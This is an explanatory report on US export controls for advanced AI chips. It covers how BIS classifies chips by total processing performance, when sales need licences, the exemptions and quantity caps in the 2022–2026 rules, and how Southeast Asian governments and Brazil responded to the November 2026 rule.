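# Licences, exemptions and quantity limits in export controls on advanced AI chips

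## How US export rules control the sale of AI chips

Export controls are laws that determine which goods may leave a country, who may receive them and for what purpose. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to the chips that companies use to train and run large AI models, chiefly to keep those chips from China's military and its AI industry. The best-known of these chips is Nvidia's H100, which is a common unit of measure in the field. A government can require a licence for each sale, exempt countries and companies that it trusts, or cap the quantity that may go to a country, a company or a data centre. US rules written between 2022 and 2026 have used all of these tools, sometimes in a single document.

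The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods with both civil and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its authority and allows it to change the rules without first inviting public comment. BIS has therefore issued most of the chip rules as "interim final rules", which take effect at once or within weeks while it gathers comments. BIS does not always draft the rules itself. Its press statement *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text of the newest rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

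### Exports, reexports and transfers

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". Handing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States also counts as an export. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another. A distributor in Singapore who forwards American servers to Vietnam therefore has to follow the EAR, as the first seller did. An in-country transfer is a change in the user or use of an item within one foreign country.

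Nothing has to move for a transfer to take place. Imagine a data centre that bought chips to serve Malaysian banks and later rents them to a Chinese AI company. The chips stay in their racks, but their use has changed. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the owner now needs a licence for that change if the volume of computing is large enough. (The November 2026 rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, because an executive order requires the term.)

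Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, which can reach buyers without passing through the United States. US export controls can still apply to these chips through the foreign direct product rules. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a product. Nearly all leading-edge chips meet this condition because chip designers and factories everywhere rely on American software and machinery. However, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that each rule applies only to a particular combination of item, destination, user and use. The October 2022 controls added two such rules directed at China, one for advanced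 chips and one for supercomputers.

The chip rule now applies to destinations worldwide. This scope comes from the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that BIS never enforced. BIS repealed most of that regulation but kept its worldwide scope, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls a major development in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip that falls under the EAR does not automatically need a licence, but its seller must find out whether it does.

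US export rules have long treated renting a chip differently from buying one. In January 2009, and again in 2014, BIS took the view that selling computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR. Until November 2026, therefore, US controls did not stop a data centre from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence, as the law firm Wiley points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows this exclusion but does not overturn it. It attaches the licence requirement to the hardware, depending on whom the data centre will serve, rather than declaring cloud access to be an export.

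### Is the chip controlled?

Suppose a distributor in California wants to send 1,000 H100s to a data-centre company in Johor, Malaysia. The distributor first has to classify the goods using BIS's numbered list of controlled items. Entry 3A090 covers high-performance chips, and 4A090 covers computers and related items built around them. Both entries date from October 2022. The suffix ".z" marks goods that belong under another entry but contain such chips or match their performance.

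A chip's place in 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP. Technical Note 2 to the entry gives the definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can in theory perform each second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula includes a 2 because data sheets count each of these as two operations. The bit length is the number of bits in each number that the chip multiplies. Without it, a chip would get a higher rating for less precise arithmetic, because a typical AI chip can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. If the rating differs between number formats, the highest one counts. The rating excludes speed gained by skipping zeros in the data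 ("sparsity"), which roughly doubles the figures in Nvidia's brochures.

Nvidia rates the main data-centre version of the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second without sparsity. That figure is already 2 × MacTOPS, so the TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The 8-bit calculation, 1,979 × 8, also gives about 15,800.

The upper tier of the entry, 3A090.a, covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100 has more than three times that. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers a band of weaker chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the density test. The 2022 version had instead combined processing speed with the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia had responded by selling versions to China with slower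 connections and nearly the same computing power.

TPP can also be used to add up the computing power of different chips. One million divided by 15,800 is about 63, so a million TPP equals 63 H100-equivalents, the computing power of 63 H100s. The order for Johor comes to 15.8 million TPP. The conversion leaves out memory, which matters a good deal in practice. Nvidia's later H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because it calculates at the same speed, but its larger and faster memory makes it better at running big models. BIS's January 2026 rule on sales to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), therefore limits both TPP, to below 21,000, and memory bandwidth, to below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's rival MI325X only just fits within these limits, with a TPP of roughly 20,900.

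### Does this sale need a licence?

A controlled chip needs a licence if its destination, buyer or use triggers a licence requirement.

Destination is the simplest factor. The chip rules are strictest for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which include China. In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which cover countries of national-security and missile-proliferation concern, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Malaysia is in neither group. The AI Diffusion Rule added a licence requirement for every country in January 2025, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) set out. In practice, however, the Johor order needed no licence on account of its destination until 19 November 2026, when BIS added Malaysia and four other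 countries that it considers prone to diversion.

Under the headquarters test, a buyer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a sale can need a licence wherever the chips go. If the Johor company belonged to a group headquartered in Shenzhen, the sale would have needed a licence from 17 November 2023, the date BIS gives in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS issued the guidance after exporters asked whether this requirement still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test from one section of the EAR to another, and BIS had then announced that it would not enforce that rule. BIS answered that the older requirement was still in force, according to a client summary by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

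BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that need a licence for goods that others may buy freely. BIS has issued a rule extending those limits to affiliates of listed companies, but has suspended it until 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

The newest licence requirement depends on how the chips will be used. Since November 2026, a seller has needed a licence for controlled chips bound for a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller has "knowledge" that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau. If the company in Johor planned to rent 800 of its 1,000 chips to an AI firm from Hangzhou, and the distributor knew it, this requirement would apply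 on top of the one for Malaysia. Morrison Foerster notes that sites sharing workloads over a network count as one data centre, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading the chips over several connected buildings.

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely, and a seller who avoids asking an awkward question may still have it. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", circumstances which suggest that goods are heading for the wrong user, use or place. It added eight more in December 2024.

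### Does an exemption apply?

An exemption here means any way to export controlled goods without an individual licence. Some exemptions are licence exceptions, which are standing permissions in the EAR for any seller who meets the conditions. The October 2023 rule created one for chips just below the main threshold. Under this exception, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023), the exporter notifies the government of the sale. Other exemptions are exclusions from a particular licence requirement. The requirement for Malaysia and the four other newly added countries does not cover companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, as long as the seller reports the transactions. The requirement for data centres with Chinese customers does not cover "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to display.

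A buyer can also get approval in advance. BIS has long allowed validated end users to receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment, and in October 2024 it opened this category to data centres. The host country's government must also give assurances, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. The authorisation covers chips and nearly everything else a data centre needs that would otherwise require a licence, except for a class of military items.

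An exclusion removes only the licence requirement it applies to. If the Johor company were a subsidiary of an American cloud provider, the distributor would not need a licence just because the chips were going to Malaysia. But it would still need one if it knew that the subsidiary was about to rent 800 of them to the firm from Hangzhou.

### How does BIS judge an application?

When no exemption applies, the distributor applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which consults other departments and decides according to a review policy. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless reviewers find a reason to refuse it. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. In a case-by-case review, BIS presumes neither approval nor denial.

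The review policy often matters more than the licence requirement, though it receives less attention, because it determines whether companies apply. In January 2026, BIS moved H200-class chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The licence requirement stayed the same, but BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because it thought companies would be more likely to apply if they had a chance of approval.

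Similar transactions can face very different licensing policies. Under the January 2026 rule, a Chinese company that orders H200s from the United States for a site in Shanghai can get case-by-case review. The rule kept a presumption of denial if that company wants the chips for a site in Malaysia, or if anyone reexports them to China from a third country. But if a Malaysian operator buys the chips and rents them to the Chinese company in large volume, the seller's application under the November 2026 data-centre requirement gets case-by-case review.

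### Where a cap can sit

A numerical limit can enter at any of these steps, and its place determines what happens to a seller who reaches it.

The thresholds used in classification usually apply to a single chip. The 4,800 TPP threshold limits each chip's performance, but a seller can ship any number of weaker chips. To cap quantity at this step, a regulator has to define the controlled item as a whole installation. The EAR's definition of a "supercomputer" comes close because it depends on the total computing capacity within a given volume of space, though BIS uses it to control end uses.

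A data centre below the 12 million TPP threshold may serve Chinese companies without a licence, but above it the seller or the operator has to apply for one. A cap on an exemption works in a similar way. The AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted small orders from licensing up to a yearly amount per buyer, and anything beyond that would have gone through ordinary licensing. Under either kind of limit, a buyer may still get more if a licence is granted.

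Some quantity limits apply when BIS reviews a licence application. To qualify for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule, an exporter must certify that its total shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An application without the required certifications faces a presumption of denial. The AI Diffusion Rule's country allocations, which capped the total computing power that BIS could license to one country over a set period, also applied at this step.

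Caps also differ in what they count. The 50% limit applies to the chips shipped (a flow), while the 12 million TPP limit applies to the computing power in place at a data centre and in use for particular customers (a stock). Confusing the two leads to large errors. A country that imports its full limit of 10,000 chips a year and retires none has 40,000 after four years. Shipments leave invoices and customs records, but the stock also changes whenever someone resells, scraps or reassigns a machine.

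### Diversion and verification

Diversion is the movement of legally exported goods to a user, place or use that the rules forbid. The Johor company would be diverting chips if it received its 1,000 H100s and then flew half of them to Shenzhen, or if it sold some to a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary without the licence that the headquarters test requires.

Because the definition of diversion depends on what the rules forbid, the amount of diversion can change even when no chip has moved and no one has behaved differently. A Malaysian data centre that rented 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company in 2025 was acting outside the scope of the EAR, according to BIS's published view of cloud services. The same contract breaks the rules if it continues without a licence beyond the 90 days that the November 2026 rule allows for existing services. The legal status of earlier deployments of this kind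 is also in dispute, and Morrison Foerster describes the new rule's assertions about it as "significant but contestable". Any comparison of diversion before and after a rule change therefore has to use the same definition for both periods.

Verification means obtaining information that shows with high confidence whether the rules have been kept. Under the January 2026 rule, an independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment before it leaves, though it may use a representative sample. The test can establish what a chip is, but not where it will be a year later or who will be logging in to it. For that, the rule relies on the buyer's own screening of its customers and on a list, supplied by the exporter with the application, of remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant certifications by whatever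 methods it thinks appropriate.

### The rules by date

Several of these rules have more than one date. For example, the AI Diffusion Rule formally took effect on 13 January 2025 and was published in the official record two days later as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Companies would have to comply from 15 May, according to the legal-news site JD Supra (2025). The table uses a rule's effective date where it has one.

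| Date | Measure | Content |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First AI chip controls | Entries 3A090 and 4A090; licence requirement for China; two foreign direct product rules |
| 17 November 2023 (issued in October) | Revised chip controls | New performance thresholds; licence requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and Macau; headquarters test |
| 2 October 2024 | Data-centre validated end users | Advance approval for data centres abroad |
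| 13 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licence requirement, exemptions and country allocations |
| May 2025 | BIS announcement | No enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule |
| 15 January 2026 | January 2026 rule | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips to China and Macau, with a 50% volume limit |
| 19 November 2026 | November 2026 rule | Licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese and other D:5 or Macau companies above 12 million TPP; licence requirement for five more countries; formal rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule |

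## The case for a licence for each sale

A licence requirement holds back a shipment until officials have reviewed it. Supporters see this as its main advantage over exemptions and caps. An exemption covers a whole class of buyers presumed safe, and a cap limits the quantity exported. Under either, chips can leave before officials have considered the company placing the order, the building where the chips will go and the company's customers.

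### What officials learn from an application

Suppose the distributor in California needs a licence to send its 1,000 H100s to Johor. Its application must name the parties to the sale, including any intermediary and the final user, and state the quantity, the value and the intended use. BIS shares such applications with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, each of which can object. If the departments disagree, a committee chaired by Commerce makes the first decision. A department that disagrees with that decision can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the president.

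Officials can also approve a sale on conditions. In November 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had received licences that September to send chips to the United Arab Emirates under updated security safeguards. The licences covered the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, or about 19,000 H100-equivalents. A licence can tailor safeguards to one company's buildings, staff and customers, whereas a general rule has to set the same safeguards for every operator in the Gulf.

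Requiring a licence for each sale lets officials act on intelligence about a buyer, which is harder to do with any other tool. The United States suspects Megaspeed International, a data-centre company in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia hardware to China. American authorities say their investigation began in 2024, and BIS inspected goods and documents at the company in June 2025 (Tham, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). Yet BIS did not blacklist Megaspeed and six affiliates until November 2026 (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). Throughout that time, shipping chips to Singapore did not in itself require a licence. If it had, officials could have held up each order on suspicion, without publishing any evidence.

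Even without a licence requirement, BIS could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List sooner, or told particular sellers by letter that they needed a licence for this buyer. But both require officials to act first, and shipments can continue until they do. A licence requirement holds each shipment until officials approve it. Much of the disagreement about licensing is over whether government delays should hold up honest buyers or expose the public to the risk of dishonest buyers getting chips.

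Some members of Congress want to review individual sales. In December 2025 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. It would give Congress 30 days to examine, and possibly block, a licence for advanced chips bound for China and other adversaries, much as it can with large arms sales. This procedure depends on licensing, because without an application for a particular sale Congress would have nothing to examine.

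### How the requirement spread beyond China

The first chip controls, in October 2022, were aimed at China, so a trader in Dubai or Hanoi could still buy A100s without a licence. Reexporting them to China required one, but a trader who intended to break the law would not apply, and by then the seller would no longer know where the chips were. In August 2023 Nvidia told investors that the US government now required licences for some A100 and H100 sales to certain customers outside China, including in parts of the Middle East.

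That October, BIS made this a general requirement for Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which include Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Qatar as well as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS said the package was meant to reinforce the 2022 controls on China's ability to buy and make advanced chips, and the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* that it aimed to close loopholes. Requiring a licence for sales to countries through which chips might pass gives officials a chance to stop a suspicious order before the first shipment, when the seller is still an American company or one of its distributors.

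BIS paired the wider requirement with quicker routes for less powerful goods, including an exemption for chips in consumer products and the notification procedure for chips just below the main threshold. For sales to China and other D:5 countries, the procedure gave the government 25 days to let a shipment proceed or demand a full licence application, according to the National Law Review.

However, the country groups were a poor guide to where chips would go next. The government had drawn up D:1 and D:4 long before AI chips became a concern. Singapore and Malaysia were in neither group, so controls on sales there depended on the headquarters test.

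For a year after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shelved the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters had reason to doubt whether even that test still applied to the most powerful chips. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that it applied anywhere outside the United States unless a licence exception was available. The guidance kept this check on new sales but told bona fide data-centre operators that, until further notice, they did not have to stop using or servicing the chips they already had, as long as they otherwise followed the EAR.

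### The five-country licence

Since 19 November 2026, sellers have also needed a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. US-headquartered buyers are excluded, subject to reporting duties. The requirement also covers reexports and transfers within a country, so if the Johor company later sold its H100s to a Malaysian competitor, that sale could need its own licence.

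BIS justifies the list on the grounds that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Elsewhere in the rule it calls the risk "unacceptable". The first description is a comparison between countries, while the second is a judgement about how much risk the United States will tolerate. A government that wants its country taken off the list would need to know which standard applies, since a country could greatly improve its customs controls and still present a higher risk than Norway.

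The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower standing for the country in the US export-control system. It threatens foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion with Entity List designations and temporary export bans.

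Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States is worth RM233 billion, according to The News International, so the threatened import restrictions could hurt the country far more than losing some data-centre hardware. That gives its government a reason to police companies that BIS cannot easily monitor from Washington.

The review policy is less clear to an outsider. In its overview of the rule, BIS promises case-by-case review under the separate remote-access control on data centres with large Chinese customers. Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) reports that Meutya Hafid, Indonesia's minister for communication and digital affairs, has said exports to her country will also get case-by-case review.

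### How the five governments responded

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the country does not enforce other countries' export controls, but that it would act against companies using it to get round them and could facilitate American checks. Ang (2026) quotes a government statement to similar effect in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, on 17 November, and the two sides agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology.

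Wong also pointed out that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 statistics reported by Tham. Companies book purchases in Singapore and have the goods sent elsewhere. This matters for licensing because the EAR treats a shipment that passes through a country as an export to its final destination. Singapore's involvement would not trigger a licence requirement for chips that a buyer pays for there and installs in Japan, though Wong still expected some effect on transshipment.

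Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said within days of the announcement that data-centre operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he also sought clarification of the licensing requirements and how they affected services to third parties. On 1 December Johari told parliament that the authorities could not enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and asked the United States for a list. Malaysia has also ordered the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to deal with the blacklisted Megaspeed companies.

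The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim limited Malaysia's cooperation on a separate matter. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he accepted a US condition that American companies making chips in Malaysia export them only to the United States, but refused to apply a similar restriction to Chinese or other foreign manufacturers. The condition covers chips made in Malaysia, so we can infer little from his refusal about whether Malaysia will help stop imported Nvidia chips from moving on to China.

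Indonesia's government said it would agree a common position among its ministries, continue to enforce its own rules against misuse, and seek talks with Washington about how licensing will work. Hafid urged data centres to know who their customers are and what they are computing. Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) reported that by 1 December the United States had said it was ready to cooperate on secure AI exports.

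Thai officials were more relaxed. Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026) reports that Narit Therdsteerasukdi, who heads the Board of Investment, expected little effect because Thailand's main regional rivals face the same terms and its largest digital investors are American companies such as Google, Microsoft and AWS. He also saw the additional reporting as a way to confirm Thai standards to investors. The central bank expected a limited impact too, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026). Smaller operators may disagree, since The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warns that the rule could raise costs and favour American cloud companies over them.

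Brazil's government said it was assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026) points out in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* that the licence could affect a supercomputer the federal government plans to buy, as well as private data centres that Redata, a national incentive scheme, is meant to attract.

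### Can BIS handle the applications?

The case for licensing depends on competent staff reviewing each application reasonably quickly. In the 2023 fiscal year, BIS processed 37,943 applications for goods of every kind, taking 38 days on average and denying 2%, according to Reuters. In August 2025, Reuters reported that turmoil at BIS had stalled thousands of applications, and a US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. Congress has since increased BIS's funding to about $235 million for 2026, up from $191 million the year before.

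A 1995 executive order requires the departments to settle an application, or refer it to the president, within 90 days. Reviews can take longer because some days don't count towards the limit, including those when BIS is waiting for more information from the applicant.

The five-country requirement need not add many cases. If every one of Malaysia's 117 approved projects filed three applications a year, the total would be 351, less than 1% of the 2023 caseload, and the American owners of some projects will not have to apply. But each case needs close attention, because reviewers have to find out who owns a data-centre company, how it is paying for the chips and whether a Chinese customer is behind the order. A $44 million budget increase helps only if BIS can hire and keep people who know how to do that.

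A licence requirement can stop trade before BIS has decided any applications. Within about ten days of the announcement, Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturing partners had told clients in the four Southeast Asian countries that Nvidia was not allowing their server orders to ship, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Antara News. Nobody outside the companies knew whether the halt was temporary. It suggests that the largest sellers do hold chips back when a new requirement arrives, which is somewhat reassuring for supporters of licensing. But it also harms legitimate buyers, who can be left with an empty building and a loan to repay even though BIS has not refused them a licence.

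The usual remedy for licensing delays is to exempt the easy cases or give them a presumption of approval. Either would leave officials more time for doubtful buyers. But the government would no longer look closely at every sale, which is part of the reason for requiring a licence for each one.

### Unpredictability and political discretion

A case-by-case standard lets officials weigh facts that nobody foresaw when the rule was written, but it also means that applicants cannot work out the decision in advance. Three days after BIS announced the rule, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for clearer guidance and support for companies. The May 2026 guidance suggests that such complaints are not merely self-interested, because exporters had been unsure for a year whether a central requirement was in force.

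Unpredictable supply also gives buyers a reason to look for other suppliers. Serpro, the Brazilian government's data-processing company, has finished testing AI equipment from China's Huawei and is negotiating to install it in federal infrastructure, according to *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* (Machado da Costa, 2026). The article appeared on 3 December, two weeks after the licence requirement took effect, so the rule is unlikely to have prompted the tests. The rule could still make choosing Huawei easier to defend in Brasília. BIS could reduce the problem by publishing the conditions that ordinarily lead to approval and reserving its discretion for orders that do not meet them, which is close to what Singapore is asking for.

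A political objection to licensing is that governments can use the power to refuse sales on security grounds for other purposes. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to stay within the existing limits. By July the government had promised to grant those licences, and in August President Trump said Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from the sales. Critics noted that the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. Companies have little recourse against such bargains or refusals, because the Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the court review that other agencies face.

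The November 2026 rule raises the same suspicion. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, and Anwar has raised the chip restrictions with the US trade representative as well as with Trump and the secretary of state. A country that wants faster licences may feel it should offer trade concessions.

Supporters can answer that officials have discretion under exemptions and quantity limits too. BIS set aside the whole AI Diffusion Rule, including its exemptions and country allocations, with an announcement. An individual licence application at least goes through several departments that can object and appeal, and it leaves a file that a congressional committee can ask to see. This is a fair reply, but these checks protect more against a rogue decision within BIS than against a president who has already chosen the outcome.

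### What if the applicant lies?

Officials start with what the applicant tells them, and a front company can name a plausible site and use. A smuggler who already has the chips can avoid applying at all. In Singapore, one of the five countries, police and customs investigated several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about server purchases.

Even a false application can help investigators, because it puts a named person's account on record, which they can compare with invoices, ownership registers and the results of a later inspection. Lying to BIS is also a crime, and a prosecutor may find it easier to prove that a statement was false than to trace every server to its final user. If a sale doesn't require a licence, the government may have no statement from the buyer to check.

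Johari's request for a list of importers shows the value of such records. Over time, licence applications and the reports on US-headquartered buyers should give Washington much of the information that he says Malaysia lacks. They will not by themselves account for chips that entered the country before November 2026, because many sales before that date needed no licence. Malaysia may not see them either, because US law restricts disclosing licensing information unless the Commerce Department decides that releasing it is in the national interest.

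## The case for exempting trusted countries and companies

BIS denies about 2% of licence applications, so its reviewers spend most of their time on sales they don't refuse. Supporters of exemptions would rather identify low-risk buyers once, let them order without further permission, and use the time saved to review unfamiliar companies.

Exemptions also help to keep allies cooperative by giving them less reason to look for another supplier. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, a law firm's client note, describes the AI Diffusion Rule's exceptions as a way to let sales without heightened security risks proceed and to share the benefits of AI broadly. A published exemption is also predictable, so a company that knows it is exempt can order chips before its data centre is finished. In the preamble to the rule, BIS noted that the Export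 Control Reform Act calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely".

The more ambitious claim is that exemptions can improve security. Buyers may accept audits, guards and limits on their customers in return for an exemption. How well this works depends on the conditions attached to each exemption, which have varied widely under US rules.

### Notification in place of a licence

In October 2023 BIS created the Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) exception for less sensitive chips. In April 2024 it moved the sales that needed no notification into a separate exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA). Neither exception covers chips in the upper tier, 3A090.a, that are designed or marketed for data centres, such as the H100. Gaming cards with a TPP above 4,800 can qualify, as can data-centre chips in the lower tier.

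NAC covers sales to China, the other D:5 countries and Macau, and to companies with headquarters there, wherever they operate. ACA covers sales to other buyers in the rest of the world, as well as transfers within China of goods already there. In the same 2024 rule, BIS added the headquarters test to its general limits on licence exceptions, to make clear that those limits also apply to Chinese companies operating abroad.

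The AI Diffusion Rule added questions to the form that exporters file for NAC's 25-day notice, according to the copy in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). The exporter would have had to list the buyer's other approvals from the past year and say whether the chips were going into a computing cluster. If they were, the exporter would also have had to give the cluster's total TPP and say whether outside customers would use it. These questions are sensible because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by ordering more of them.

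During the notice period, the government can withdraw the NAC exception for a particular sale by requiring a licence application. It can't do this under ACA, because it isn't told about sales beforehand. Both exceptions depend mainly on the chip rather than the buyer, and NAC is available even to the buyers the United States trusts least.

### The exception for 18 allies

The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence for every country, so it needed a much larger exemption for allies. This exemption, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), covered the most powerful data-centre chips and applied in the United States and 18 other places. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Ireland, Spain and Italy. The others were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A buyer could qualify only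 if it, its headquarters and its ultimate parent were all located within this group of 19.

Each buyer signed a one-time certificate, the wording of which appears in *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The buyer agreed to get BIS's permission before passing the chips to a company located or headquartered outside the group, or renting them to such a company to train the most advanced closed AI models. According to the law firm Covington, these were models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, unless an openly published model was already as capable. A French cloud provider could have sold ordinary computing services to a Polish customer, but would have needed permission to let that customer train such a model.

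The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving a cumulative 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. Otherwise the seller could keep it on file. The text sets no period for this count and doesn't specify who should add up purchases from several sellers. A buyer that took 10,000 H100s from each of two suppliers might have passed the threshold without either supplier knowing it had to report.

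AIA had no procedure for withdrawing eligibility from an individual buyer, but BIS could have put the buyer on the Entity List or removed its country from the group. A buyer would also have lost eligibility if a company from outside the group had taken it over. The exception was still in the eCFR in August 2026, long after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

The November 2026 rule then abolished the worldwide licence requirement, which left AIA with nothing to exempt, and BIS also gave up the conditions attached to the exemption. A French-owned company buying for a site in France, for example, now needs no destination-based licence and doesn't have to sign the promises AIA required.

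### Factories and warehouses

Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept one exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), from the AI Diffusion Rule. An AI chip may pass through a chip factory, a packaging plant, a server assembler and a warehouse before it reaches a customer, often in several countries. Requiring a licence for each movement would create a lot of paperwork about companies that never intend to use the chips.

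As BIS wrote it in January 2025, ACM lets a "private sector end user" receive chips to develop, produce or store them. No government other than the US government may control the company. It cannot be in China, another D:5 country or Macau, or have its headquarters or ultimate parent there. The finished goods must be for customers outside those places unless BIS has authorised otherwise. Covington points out that the company also can't use the chips to train an AI model.

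Companies using ACM must keep a system that accounts for the controlled items entering and leaving each facility, and update the records at least every six months. They don't have to notify BIS or send it a certificate. The exemption ends when the chips leave for their final customer, since that shipment needs its own licence or exception if a licence requirement applies.

Electronics companies assemble or store a lot of hardware in Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore, so ACM became more useful when those countries came under a licence requirement in November 2026. But the six-month interval is a weakness. If 1,000 H100s vanished from a warehouse in Penang in February, the records might not have to show it until July.

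### Approving a data-centre operator in advance

Validated end-user status asks the most of buyers. The AI Diffusion Rule split the version for data centres into two.

A universal validated end user had to have its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States or one of the 18 allies. After one successful application, it could build data centres anywhere except D:5 countries and Macau. It had to notify BIS 180 days before any chips went to a new location and 60 days before moving chips between countries. BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days.

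National status was open to companies from anywhere except D:5 countries and Macau, but each approval covered only one country. Applicants had to list their current and potential customers and show how they could verify that the chips had stayed in the country. The United States could seek assurances from the host government before approving an application. Under either status, a company's chips did not count against the host country's allocation, but BIS set separate limits for each status.

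The owner of the chips applies for the status. In its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS acknowledged that different companies may own the building, guard it, own the chips, run the cybersecurity and use the computing power. An applicant that cannot vouch for all of this must name the other companies, which may have to give written assurances. A separate company that operates the chips needs its own status.

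The security duties, which AGORA reproduces, go well beyond a signed promise:

- Data centres must meet the standard that the US government sets for cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor has to certify this every year.
- The core server area can have no windows. The site needs either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
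- Nobody who has worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services may have unescorted access. The same goes for other D:5 countries and Macau. People who have worked for companies headquartered there need additional vetting.
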